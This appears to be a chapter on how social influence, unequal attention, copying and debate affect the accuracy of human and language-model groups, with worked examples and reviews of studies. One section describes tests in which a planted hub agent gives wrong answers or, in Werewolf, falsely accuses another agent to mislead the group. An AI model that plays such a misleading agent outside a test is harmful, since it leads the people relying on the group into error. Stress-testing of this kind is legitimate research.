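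Mavrodiev and Schweitzer conclude that social influence is neither good nor bad in itself, but tends to help groups that start far from the truth and harm groups that start close to it. They add in their conclusion that this applies only to groups that start below the truth. Their examples do not include a group that starts far too high. According to the equation, influence would increase such a group's already large error.

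In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) also found that whether influence helps depends on the first estimates. In their reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people, groups were more likely to improve after contact when a lognormal curve fitted their first estimates better than a normal curve did. Their explanation differs, however, because it relies on some members having more influence than others, which moves even the arithmetic mean.

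Mavrodiev and colleagues suggest, based on the model, that someone who has an idea of how far off a group is could encourage its members to exchange views or strengthen their confidence in their own opinions. It would be more direct to correct the group's estimate. A planner who knows that a group's geometric mean tends to be 20 per cent too low can add 25 per cent to it. Influence in this model adds no information to the first opinions, and anyone who has the five first opinions in the example can calculate 58, 67 and 86 without letting the members meet.

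### The scale on which agents update

The geometric mean drifts because the agents and the observer use different scales. The agents move along the ordinary number line, where a step from 10 to 20 is the same size as a step from 340 to 350. The observer takes logarithms and then averages. If the agents also adjusted their estimates on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean would not move.

If we replace each opinion in the equation by its logarithm, and the group mean by the mean of the logarithms, the same derivation shows that the mean of the logarithms stays constant. The geometric mean therefore stays constant too, at 47 in the example. If influence has half the weight, the members settle at about 22, 31, 43, 61 and 128. Their arithmetic mean falls from 100 to 57, so an observer who reported it would see influence lower the group's answer.

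In general, when agents all update with the same weights on some scale, their average on that scale stays the same, but any other average can change. If they reach complete agreement, they agree on their original average on that scale.

The effect also depends on which average the members see. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, each person forms a weighted geometric mean of their own estimate and the social information. When people see everyone's estimates, the social information is in effect the geometric mean, which the rule leaves unchanged on average. When they see only the arithmetic mean, the rule predicts an upward shift. If the five members see their arithmetic mean, 100, and each moves halfway towards it on the logarithmic scale, their geometric mean rises from 47 to 68. Moving halfway on the ordinary scale would raise it further, to 86.

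For forecasts of events, a third natural scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. On this scale, a move from 0.9 to 0.99 is much larger than one from 0.5 to 0.59. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Their mean probability is 0.80, but their mean log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.91. If they update on probabilities, their mean stays at 0.80 however long they talk. If they instead move halfway to the group's mean log-odds, they settle at 0.76, 0.90 and 0.97, and their mean probability rises to 0.88. This improves the group's Brier score if the event happens and worsens it if it does not.

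A claim that discussion raised or lowered a group's average therefore means little unless we know how the members update and which average the observer used. Researchers have fitted both the ordinary and the logarithmic rule to data from the same experiment with people, and language models may follow either rule or neither.

### Whether lost diversity is a loss

Mavrodiev and Schweitzer count greater final diversity as a better outcome, on the grounds that the wisdom of crowds requires diverse opinions. By this standard, influence always does some harm because it always reduces diversity.

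However, by the diversity identity, collective error equals the members' average squared error minus diversity. On the ordinary scale the model keeps the group's mean fixed, so its collective error is fixed too, and any fall in diversity must come with an equal fall in the average squared error. With a truth of 60, the five members in the example have a collective error of 1,600 throughout. When influence has half the weight, diversity drops from 16,200 to 4,050 and the average squared error drops from 17,800 to 5,650, so the members become more accurate on average.

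On the logarithmic scale, influence can make the group's answer worse even as its members become more accurate on average. When the true value is 40 and influence gets half the weight, collective error rises from 0.02 to 0.58, while average individual error falls from 1.52 to 0.84. Influence therefore hurts someone who needs one answer from the group but helps someone who will consult a single member at random. The collective error already includes all the damage to the group's answer, so adding the loss of diversity would count that damage twice.

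Something similar happens with people. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), 216 people revised their estimates after seeing those of others. The spread of the estimates narrowed and individual accuracy improved substantially, but the accuracy of the group's median barely changed.

Losing diversity is a problem when somebody uses the spread of opinions to judge how uncertain the answer is. In the example where the true answer is 40, the first opinions range from 10 to 350 and one member is exactly right. Once members give the group average more than a third of the weight, even the lowest opinion is above 40. At half the weight, the opinions range from 55 to 225, and an observer who trusted that range would rule out the true answer.

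The wisdom-of-crowds indicator tracks this. It is found by sorting the opinions and discarding the lowest and highest together, pair by pair, for as long as the remaining range still contains the truth. The more pairs one can discard, the more central the truth is. With a hundred agents, the indicator runs from 0, when the truth lies outside all the opinions, to 50, when it lies between the middle two. In the simulations with the truth 11 per cent above the starting point, the indicator began at 46 and moderate influence raised it to 50, even though diversity fell. With the truth 11 per cent below, it began at 43 and influence only lowered it, so a narrow spread of opinions is misleading in this case, though accurate in the first.

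In the model without noise, losing diversity destroys no information that someone could have used later. All deviations from the group average shrink by the same factor, so anyone who knows the factor can reverse the shrinkage and recover the first opinions. Noise makes this recovery increasingly inaccurate, because it does not shrink along with the deviations and so makes up a growing part of the remaining differences.

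### When agents see every opinion

In the basic model the members learn only the average. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds*, also simulate agents who see every individual opinion and pay more attention to those near their own. Agent i gives the opinion of agent j the weight

w_ij = K_i / (1 + e^(|x_j − x_i|/r))

where K_i is chosen to make agent i's weights add up to one. The authors reuse the letter α for r, but it has a different job here. It sets how far away an opinion can be and still count. Take an agent at 0.05 who looks at an opinion of 0.10. If r is 0.01, that opinion gets about 1 per cent of the weight of an identical one. If r is 0.2, it gets 88 per cent.

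The simulations used the same starting distributions and truths as before. All the effects were stronger than when agents saw only the average. A group that started far below the truth gained more, and a group that started close to it usually lost more. Diversity collapsed even when conviction was strong, and influence helped an already accurate group in a much smaller range of settings. The authors conclude that more information about others' opinions makes a distorted outcome more likely.

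The comparison may not support that conclusion, because the two rules differ in the total pull on each agent as well as in what the agents see. In the basic model the pull towards the mean has strength α, which ranged from 0 to 1. In the other version the weights add up to one whatever r is. Most first opinions lay within about 0.1 of one another, so for most values of r an agent weighted them almost equally. The pull on it was then close to that in the basic model with α at its maximum of 1. (The printed equation also divides the pull by the number of agents. With a hundred agents this would almost eliminate influence, contrary to the reported results, so the simulations presumably left out the division.) A fair test would hold the total pull constant and change only what the agents see.

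The arithmetic mean is also no longer exactly constant in this version. K_i differs between agents, so one agent can pull another more strongly than the other pulls back, and their changes in opinion need not cancel.

The evidence from people suggests the opposite. Jayles and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to an average than to a full list of the estimates behind it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reanalyses data in which the geometric mean of people's estimates rose when they saw the group's arithmetic mean, but did not change significantly when they saw every estimate.

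## How unequal influence makes a group less accurate

In the basic model of the previous section, every member hears the same group average, so every first opinion counts equally in the final mean. In most real groups, members listen to some people more than to others. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model that allows for this. In each round, every member replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees. If a few members get most of the attention, their private errors no longer cancel against everyone else's, and the group's answer can be poor even when nobody's first opinion is biased.

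### The weight matrix

Write T_ij for the weight that member i gives to the opinion of member j. No weight is negative, and each member's weights, including the one for its own opinion, add up to 1. The table of all these weights, with one row per member, is the weight matrix T. The opinions in the next round are

x_i(t+1) = T_i1 x_1(t) + T_i2 x_2(t) + … + T_in x_n(t)

Because the weights add up to 1, member i's opinion changes by the sum of T_ij(x_j − x_i) over all j. Each other member therefore moves it in proportion to the gap between their opinions, so this is another form of proportionate updating. The rule doesn't include own conviction, which would draw a member back to its first opinion, though a member can still give weight to its current one.

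Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give an example with three members. A listens equally to B and C, B listens only to A, and C listens only to B. If their first opinions are 100, 200 and 300, they hold 250, 100 and 200 after one round, and 150, 250 and 100 after two. The opinions fluctuate before settling at 180, although the mean of the first opinions was 200.

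The figure of 180 comes from the influence weights, which are the shares of the members' first opinions in the final one. Write w_j for the influence weight of member j. These weights add up to 1 and satisfy

w_j = w_1 T_1j + w_2 T_2j + … + w_n T_nj

so a member is influential if influential members listen to it. (In the language of matrices, w is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. Google's original ranking of web pages rests on a similar calculation.) In the example, w is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. If we average the opinions with these weights, the result is the same after every round, just as the plain mean stays constant in the equal-weight model. Once everyone agrees, the weighted average is simply the opinion they share, so they must agree on 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.2 × 300 = 180.

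Two conditions guarantee that the members will agree. First, there must be a chain of attention from every member to every other. Second, the lengths of the closed loops of attention must have no common divisor greater than 1, because otherwise opinions can cycle. For instance, if two members each adopt the other's opinion, they swap opinions for ever. Opinions would also cycle in the example if C listened to A instead of B, because A would then keep exchanging opinions with the other two. When the first condition holds, the second also holds if at least one member gives some weight to its own current opinion.

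### A group with one hub

Suppose the first opinions have independent errors with the same variance σ². The variance of the final opinion is then σ² times the sum of the squared influence weights. An average of m independent members has variance σ²/m, so

effective number = 1 / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²)

This equals n when all the influence weights are 1/n, and it is smaller in every other case.

Consider a star network, in which one hub exchanges opinions with everyone and the others hear only the hub. The hub gives half its weight to itself and divides the other half equally among the others. Each of the others gives half to the hub and half to itself. The equation for the hub's influence weight is

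w_hub = ½ w_hub + ½ (1 − w_hub)

so w_hub is one half in a group of any size. The other n − 1 members share the remaining half equally, and the effective number is 4(n − 1)/n. It is 3.6 for ten members and 3.996 for a thousand, and it never reaches four.

If ten members of such a group all start at the true value of 100 and the hub starts at 160, the plain mean is about 105, but the group agrees on 130.

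The result depends on how much weight the hub gives the other members. If it instead weights all n members equally, including itself, its influence weight falls towards one third as the group grows, and the effective number approaches nine. More generally, when all attention is mutual and each member weights everyone it hears equally, a member's influence is proportional to the number of members it hears.

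Unequal influence makes a group less accurate when a member has more influence because of its position but its judgement is no better than that of the others. It does no harm if the influential members are correspondingly well informed. For independent, unbiased opinions, the most accurate weighted average gives each member a weight proportional to one over its error variance. In a group of 101, a weight of one half would be ideal for the hub if its typical error were a tenth of everyone else's.

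### When a growing group becomes accurate

Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if, for any margin of error, the probability that everyone's final opinion falls within that margin of the truth approaches 1 as the society grows. They assume that the first opinions are independent, are right on average and lie within a fixed range, and that each has an error variance of at least some positive minimum. The minimum rules out societies that succeed only because somebody already knows the answer. Under these assumptions, a society is wise if and only if its largest influence weight shrinks to zero as it grows.

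This follows from the bounds on the effective number. If the largest influence weight is w_max, the sum of squared weights lies between w_max² and w_max, so its reciprocal, the effective number, lies between 1/w_max and 1/w_max². The effective number therefore grows without limit if and only if w_max goes to zero. In the star, where w_max is one half, it is between two and four.

A group can fail this test even if no member gives much weight to any other. Suppose everyone gives 1 per cent of their weight to one commentator and 99 per cent to themselves, while the commentator gives 1 per cent to the others combined. By the same equation as before, the commentator's influence weight is again one half. A member's influence depends on the balance between the weight it receives from others and the weight it gives them. If the commentator gave all its weight to the others, its influence would drop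 to about 1 per cent.

A commentator who keeps even 1 per cent of the influence as the society grows violates Golub and Jackson's condition for wisdom. They prove that a society is not wise if everyone keeps paying some minimum share of attention, directly or through others, to a group of bounded size. But the theorem concerns the limit as a society grows indefinitely, which no panel reaches. With a commentator who has 1 per cent of the influence, a group of a thousand is still worth about 927 independent members. For a panel of fixed size, this effective number is more informative than whether the condition for wisdom holds.

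How quickly a group agrees does not indicate how accurate its answer is. The group with the 1 per cent commentator reaches the same answer as the star, but its ordinary members take about 69 rounds to halve the differences among themselves, compared with one round in the star.

The theorem also depends on linear averaging. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2021), in *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, studied a broader class of rules, including rules under which members discount extreme opinions or are drawn to them. Under these rules, the random variation in the group's answer disappears if each member's influence vanishes fast enough as the group grows. The answer is sure to be correct only if the errors and the updating rule are also symmetric. Otherwise a large group can agree firmly on a wrong value, an error the economists call the bias of the crowd. The geometric mean's upward drift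 in the previous section likewise came from the updating rule and not from anyone's influence.

### Counting the same information twice

The first round of averaging can be sensible. If the opinions a member hears have independent, normally distributed errors, a statistician would also average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Repeating the procedure in later rounds is a mistake because the opinions are no longer independent.

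Suppose A and C each hear only B, while B hears both, and everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they have, including their own. After one round, B holds the average of all three first opinions, which is the best possible estimate if they are equally reliable. A now holds the average of A's and B's first opinions, and C the average of B's and C's. When B averages again in the second round, B's first opinion is counted again through both A and C. It now makes up 44 per cent of B's estimate, and the other two make up 28 per cent each. The group eventually settles on an estimate in which B's first opinion has 43 per cent of the weight and the other two have 29 per cent each.

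DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Because of it, influence in their model depends on members' connections as well as their accuracy. B could avoid the error by no longer updating after the first round, and A and C could avoid it by then adopting B's opinion, but to work this out they would need to know who listens to whom. In a large network they would have to trace every opinion back through many conversations, and Golub and Jackson consider fully rational learning infeasible there.

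Repetition reduces accuracy even more when some members start without an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to this case. Roughly, each informed member's opinion first spreads to the nearest uninformed members, and its final weight depends on how many it reaches and how well connected they are. For example, ten members of an equally connected group of a hundred might start with an opinion. If one opinion reaches 55 members and the other nine reach five each (counting the sources), the group's final estimate is only about as accurate as an equal average of three independent opinions. A network that would be wise if everyone started with an opinion can therefore use only a fraction of the available information.

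### Giving more weight to those who were right before

Members might correct unequal influence by learning whom to trust. In Eger (2018), *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, agents discuss a long series of topics and learn the truth after each one. Each agent then adds a fixed amount to the weight it gives anyone whose opinion was within a set distance of the truth.

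Large groups become accurate on later topics if all first opinions are unbiased. If some members are biased, the group's final opinion is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased first opinions, and it can be arbitrarily far from the truth if enough members are biased.

The rule fails because it rewards closeness on single topics, and a biased member can often be close. Suppose half the members are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20. The other half guess 5 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The unbiased members come within 5 of the truth 20 per cent of the time, and the biased ones 48 per cent. If that counts as close, the biased half gets about 71 per cent of the weight. In a very large group the private errors cancel, and the answer is about 3.5 too high. An average of the unbiased members alone would have been almost exactly right.

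For someone who can consult only one member, the biased half is the better choice. A record of individual hits identifies the best source for a single opinion, but not the best members of a large crowd, who can be different people.

It also matters whether the agents score first opinions or final ones. Eger considers both. Agents who reach a consensus all hold the same final opinion, so scoring it rewards everyone or no one, regardless of who was right at the start.

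### Limited attention in groups of language models

DeGroot's model takes the weights as given. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest why the weights might be very unequal among language models. They argue that because an agent (one running copy of a model) can read only a limited amount of text at a time, it takes in only part of what other agents send and concentrates on the most prominent sources.

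In their model each source has a score for each reader, which is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's social power. Social power is a measure of how central a source is in the network. A reader's weight on a source is proportional to

score^(1/k)

where k is the attention width (β in the paper). If one source scores twice as high as another, it gets twice the weight when k is 1, about a thousand times the weight when k is 0.1, and only 7 per cent more when k is 10.

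Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about two regimes. In the narrow regime, every other agent's favourite source is a single hub, and the hub has its own favourite. As k shrinks, the hub and its favourite each approach half of the total influence, and the effective number approaches two. The effective number is at most eight as long as every agent gives at least half its weight to its favourite.

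This ceiling is the same for a group of any size, but the width that guarantees it varies with group size. When agents have more sources to read, the favourite needs a bigger lead to keep half the weight. If the hub's lead in score stays the same, the width that guarantees the ceiling is about 2.6 times narrower for agents with a thousand sources than for agents with ten.

In the wide regime, agents weight all their sources equally. If exposure is mutual, the effective number approaches

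(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)² / (d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²)

where d_i is the number of sources agent i can see. This equals n only if every agent sees the same number. In a star whose members also count their own opinions, it stays below nine, as in the second version of the hub above. Wide attention therefore can't rescue a group whose network is itself very unequal.

### A rule that equalises influence

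Each agent's row of weights adds up to 1, but nothing limits the column total, which is the weight an agent receives from everyone. Liu and colleagues propose to control this total with prices. Every source starts with a price of 1. Each agent divides the weight it would give a source by that source's price, then rescales its weights to add up to 1. After each round, the source's price is multiplied by the total weight it received, so the prices of popular sources rise.

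The prices stop changing when every source receives a total weight of 1. Equal influence weights of 1/n then satisfy the equation for w, and the effective number is n.

In a star of eleven members, the hub at first receives a total weight of 5.5 and each of the others 0.55. Dividing each weight by the total its recipient receives makes these totals equal in a single update. The hub now gives one eleventh of its weight to each member, including itself, and each of the others gives one eleventh to the hub and ten elevenths to itself. This removes the hub's advantage, but the others now revise their judgements much more slowly.

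For numerical estimates, this rule only restores the plain mean of the first opinions, which can be calculated without any discussion. If some agents are known to be more precise, a variant can aim to give them more weight, but one could also apply those weights directly to the first opinions. The rule is more useful when agents need to exchange facts or reasons.

### Tests with a planted hub

Most of the tests used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In HiddenBench, each agent holds a different clue to a problem that none can solve alone. In one, a team must choose a refuge after a chemical spill. Every agent knows that a lodge is on the official list of safe sites, but only one knows that the road to it has been washed out. Liu and colleagues set the agent at the hub to always give the same wrong answer. In Werewolf, a game about finding a hidden culprit, the culprit sat at the hub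 and accused someone else. In Debate, agents answered multiple-choice questions and revised their answers after reading other agents' answers.

| Task | Condition | Correct with narrow attention (k = 0.1) | Correct with wide attention (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents | Misleading hub | 8% | 73% |
| | Misleading hub, equalised | 67% | 60% |
| | No misleading hub | 58% | 72% |
| Werewolf, 6 agents | Misleading hub | 0% | 87% |
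| | Misleading hub, equalised | 55% | 48% |
| | No misleading hub | 71% | 91% |
| Debate, 8 agents | Misleading hub | 30% | 37% |
| | Misleading hub, equalised | 33% | 30% |
| | No misleading hub | 35% | 31% |

In the first two tasks, narrow attention greatly reduced accuracy when the hub was wrong, and a larger group did not help. With 24 agents, accuracy on HiddenBench was 5 per cent with narrow attention and 77 per cent with wide. Equalising recovered much of the lost accuracy, though in Werewolf the recovery fell from 55 per cent with six agents to 24 per cent with sixteen. When attention was already wide, however, equalising reduced accuracy in Werewolf from 87 to 48 per cent.

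The experiment shows what happens when a designer hides most of the group from its members, but it does not establish that language models' own attention is narrow. A program uses k to decide which messages each agent gets, and the model never receives k. The program adds the highest-weighted sources until they cover 90 per cent of the weight, then withholds the rest. With narrow attention, an agent often sees only the hub's message.

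Some of the damage comes from agents not seeing useful clues, rather than from herding. In Werewolf with sixteen agents, accuracy was only 16 per cent with narrow attention even without the false accusation, compared with 59 per cent with wide attention. Attention width made little difference in Debate, where every agent can attempt the question alone and no single hub dominates.

A simpler test comes closer to the theory. Twelve copies of a smaller Qwen model each received a noisy estimate of a number, and a leader at the hub held to a wrong estimate. The group's error was 41.5 with narrow attention and 5.4 with wide attention. With narrow attention, the error was also low, at 5.5, when social power did not affect the weights. Across a larger set of such runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the influence weights explained 74 per cent of the variation in the groups' estimates, whereas the plain mean of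 the first opinions explained 28 per cent. Weighted averaging described the agents' behaviour fairly well, at least in this setting.

Giving models more to read does not always improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues repeated HiddenBench with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer, its accuracy without a misleading hub fell from 55 to 33 per cent as attention widened. They attribute the drop to the model's weaker reasoning.

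The theory behind the equalising rule assumes that the agents' initial errors are independent and average zero, so the rule addresses herding but not shared error. Copies of one model can have errors that are far from independent. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the correlation was 0.91. For 24 agents with independent errors, replacing a hub that has half the influence with equal weights raises the effective number of independent agents from 3.8 to 24. With a correlation of 0.91, the same change raises it only from 1.07 to 1.09.

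## What happens when agents copy answers in proportion to their frequency

Verdicts such as "guilty" or "option B" can't be averaged as numerical estimates can, so a panel member that hears a different verdict can only keep its own or switch. Under proportionate updating, a member adopts each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the answers it sees. If 60 per cent of them are right, it adopts a right one with probability 0.6. This rule leaves a group's expected accuracy unchanged, but a particular group can still lose the correct majority it started with.

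### The voter model

In the voter model, which probabilists have studied since the 1970s, a random member copies the current answer of another random member, and the process repeats. Suppose six of ten members have the right answer. The number of right answers rises by one if a wrong member copies a right one, which has probability 4/10 × 6/9. It falls by one if a right member copies a wrong one, which has probability 6/10 × 4/9. Both probabilities are about 27 per cent, so the expected number after the step is still six. The same holds for any other split, so the number of right answers is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value.

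The actual number of right answers keeps changing until all ten members agree, after which it stays at ten or zero. Since the expected share of right answers is still 0.6, everyone must end up right in 60 per cent of runs and wrong in the other 40 per cent. If the members had voted before copying, the right answer would have won by six to four every time.

Copying reduces accuracy more in a large group. If 101 members are each independently right with probability 0.6, the majority of their first answers is right 98 per cent of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, they agree on the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, no better than asking one member.

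### The Pólya urn

Agents in the voter model discard their old answers, but in a debate earlier answers often stay in the transcript and influence later ones. The Pólya urn models this. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each ball represents an answer on record, and each draw represents an agent copying one of those answers.

Suppose the urn starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. With probability 0.6 the first draw is right, and the share of right balls rises to 7/11, or 0.636. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the share falls to 6/11, or 0.545. The expected share is 0.6 × 0.636 + 0.4 × 0.545 = 0.6. The same reasoning applies to every later draw, so the share is again a martingale. However, each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up, and the share settles at some value between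 0 and 1 without reaching unanimity.

Early luck determines that value. Over many runs, the final shares follow a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. The share ends below one half with probability 130/512, which is also the chance of getting at least six heads in nine tosses of a fair coin. So about 25 per cent of runs end with a wrong majority, although the expected share stays at 0.6 throughout.

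If 1,001 independent agents were each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority would be wrong less than once in a billion questions. Draws from the urn are not independent, because each one changes the odds for the rest. Any two draws have a correlation of 1/11, so even an endless series has an effective number of only eleven. A majority vote of eleven independent agents would be wrong about 25 per cent of the time, as is the majority of a long series of draws.

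The risk of a wrong majority depends on how many independent answers are on record before copying starts. When runs start with three right balls and two wrong ones, 31 per cent end with a wrong majority, compared with only about 2 per cent when they start with sixty right and forty wrong.

### Following the majority outright

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a more abrupt kind of herding, the information cascade. Agents take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a private clue and sees the earlier agents' answers, but not their clues.

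Suppose the two answers are equally likely at first, each clue is right with probability 0.6, and an agent follows its own clue when the evidence is tied. The first two agents both follow their own clues. If they agree, the third agent knows of two clues for that answer and at most one against it, so it copies them regardless of its own clue. Its choice therefore gives the fourth agent no new evidence, so the fourth agent copies too, as does every agent after it.

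The first two agents are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. If they differ, their clues cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The cascade is therefore right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. By the time ten agents have answered, 97 per cent of groups are in a cascade, so the thousandth agent is hardly more accurate than the tenth.

Later agents in a cascade, unlike those that copy in proportion, are more accurate than a single clue would make them, because each agent weighs the evidence sensibly. But once the cascade begins, the agents' choices no longer reveal their clues, so a unanimous answer may be based on only two clues. This makes cascades fragile, because a single published clue against the popular answer gives the next agent reason to use its own.

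Agents can avoid a cascade if they all answer before seeing anyone else's answer, as language models usually do at the start of a debate. Those first answers can be put to a vote, so the debate is worth running only if it improves on that vote.

### Debate as a running tally

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model debate as a process much like the Pólya urn. Every agent keeps a tally for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has just seen, including its own, to its tallies. (In the full model, an agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the beta distribution to more than two options, and then draws its answer from those. The extra step does not alter the overall chance of any answer.)

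Write a for an agent's tally for the right answer, S for the sum of all its tallies, and p = a/S for its probability of answering correctly. If it sees n answers, of which c are right, its new probability is

(a + c)/(S + n)

The expected value of c is the sum of the probabilities with which the agents it sees answer correctly. If the average of those probabilities equals the agent's own p, the expected value of c is np. Since a = pS, the agent's expected new probability is

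(pS + np)/(S + n) = p

so each agent's accuracy is a martingale. Nothing in the rule depends on which answer is right.

For example, suppose five identical agents each start with tallies of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. On average three of the five answer correctly, which leaves p, each agent's chance of answering correctly, at 9/15 = 0.6. If four do, p rises to 0.67, and if only one does, it falls to 0.47. In about 9 per cent of debates, the first exchange makes every agent more likely to be wrong than right.

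Like members who keep averaging in DeGroot's model, agents who follow this rule count the same information more than once.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual agents, and a vote after the debate can still be less accurate than one before it. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time, but a vote after one exchange is right 67.5 per cent of the time, because the agents have all reacted to the same random answers. With starting tallies of 0.6 and 0.4, which the first exchange easily outweighs, the vote after the exchange is right 64.6 per cent of the time. The effect reverses on questions where each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time. A vote among such agents is less accurate than a single agent, and in the first version of the example one exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7 to 32.5 per cent.

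### The symmetry condition

The proof works only if each agent's accuracy equals the average accuracy of the agents it sees, including itself. Choi and colleagues show that this holds when identical agents all see one another, when agents see only their own answers, and when identical agents debate in separate groups.

When agents see only their neighbours, an agent's expected accuracy can change from one round to the next. Suppose three identical agents stand in a line, each with a tally of 1 for right and 1 for wrong, and only the first answers correctly. Counting their own, the agents at the ends see two answers each and the middle one sees three. After they add these to their tallies, their probabilities of answering correctly are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The average is 0.38, which is below the middle agent's 0.40, so the middle agent can expect its accuracy to fall in the next round. If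 only the first agent had been wrong, the middle agent could expect a rise.

Average accuracy can also change when some agents have larger tallies, which make them harder to move. Suppose agent A is right with probability 0.9 and has a total tally of 10, while agent B is right with probability 0.5 and has a total tally of 2. After one exchange, A's expected accuracy is 0.87 and B's is 0.60, so their average rises from 0.70 to 0.73. If the tallies were swapped, the average would fall to 0.67. Debate therefore helps in this model if the agents who are harder to move are also more often right.

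### Five-agent debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after several rounds of debate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B in debates where every agent saw all the others' answers.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Vote, no debate | Vote after five rounds |
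|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 67.0 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text (HH-RLHF) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 50.7 |
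| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 70.5 |

Two rounds of debate averaged 73.8 per cent, which was better than five rounds but still below the vote. Debates in which agents saw answers from only some of the others, or in which a central agent combined the answers, also fell short of the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, a single agent averaged 62.0 per cent, the vote 72.4 per cent and the best form of debate 69.9 per cent.

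Most of the vote's lead over five-round debate comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, the vote averaged 69.1 per cent and debate 68.6, and debate scored higher on three. The results therefore do not show that debate is generally harmful. Debate's lead on those three was at most two points, and it used several times as many model calls. On the last benchmark, which resembles the work of an AI judge, every method scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

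The evidence that accuracy behaves like a martingale is also mixed. Over five rounds, the agents' average individual accuracy changed by about a point or less on four benchmarks, but fell by 4 to 9 points on arithmetic, school mathematics and formal logic. Choi and colleagues call the trajectories essentially flat. On arithmetic, the agents' average was already 54 per cent in the first round listed, compared with 81 per cent for an agent working alone. Much of this drop seems to have come with the first exchange, which neutral copying cannot explain. In a more direct test on formal logic, Choi and colleagues repeated single rounds five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy stayed within about two points of its value before the round.

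Earlier studies had often found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues suspect that some of those gains came from the software that extracts the final answer from each agent's text. With one earlier method, debate scored 75.3 per cent on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0. When the agents had to write their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 per cent and voting scored 94.0.

The researchers also tried to make debate favour correct answers. When any agent that had once given the right answer kept it for good, five-round debate averaged 82.9 per cent. This requires the answer key, so it shows only how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In the first, agents who agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In the second, each agent adopted the majority answer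 with a probability of 30 per cent. After five rounds they averaged 75.2 and 75.8 per cent respectively, better than ordinary debate but worse than voting on the initial answers.

These were small models, and the pattern may differ with newer ones. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the benchmarks, voting and debate differed by at most about 1.5 points. Newer models may also copy much less than the tally model assumes. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports that they ended debates on opinion questions with their original choice in over 90 per cent of comparisons.

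### When one good argument outweighs several bad ones

Agents in the tally model count answers but ignore the reasons for them. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead models agents that treat each response as evidence about how to interpret the task, with some responses being stronger evidence than others.

Suppose two interpretations start out equally plausible. One agent gives a response that is 100 times as likely under the correct interpretation as under the wrong one, and six agents give responses that are each twice as likely under the wrong one. If the responses are independent, the six together favour the wrong interpretation by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, so the single good response outweighs them. If each of the six were three times as likely under the wrong interpretation, the factor would be 3⁶ = 729, and they would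 outweigh the good response.

Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats an initial vote under several assumptions. The most important are that at least one first response fits the correct interpretation best, and that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Independence is doubtful after the first round, when agents have read one another's answers. To support their result, Hu and colleagues also prove that a round with a response that best fits the correct interpretation leads to better answers than a round without one. This does not establish that accuracy rises each round, since one good response can improve the odds and still be outweighed.

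In the experiments, seven copies of a model judged answers on six benchmarks. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. It gained only 0.3 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 4.1. Gemini-2.0-Flash, the strongest model tested, gained on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. This fits the idea that agents must recognise a good argument to benefit from one. On one benchmark, most panels became unanimously right or wrong within two rounds, much as in the voter model.

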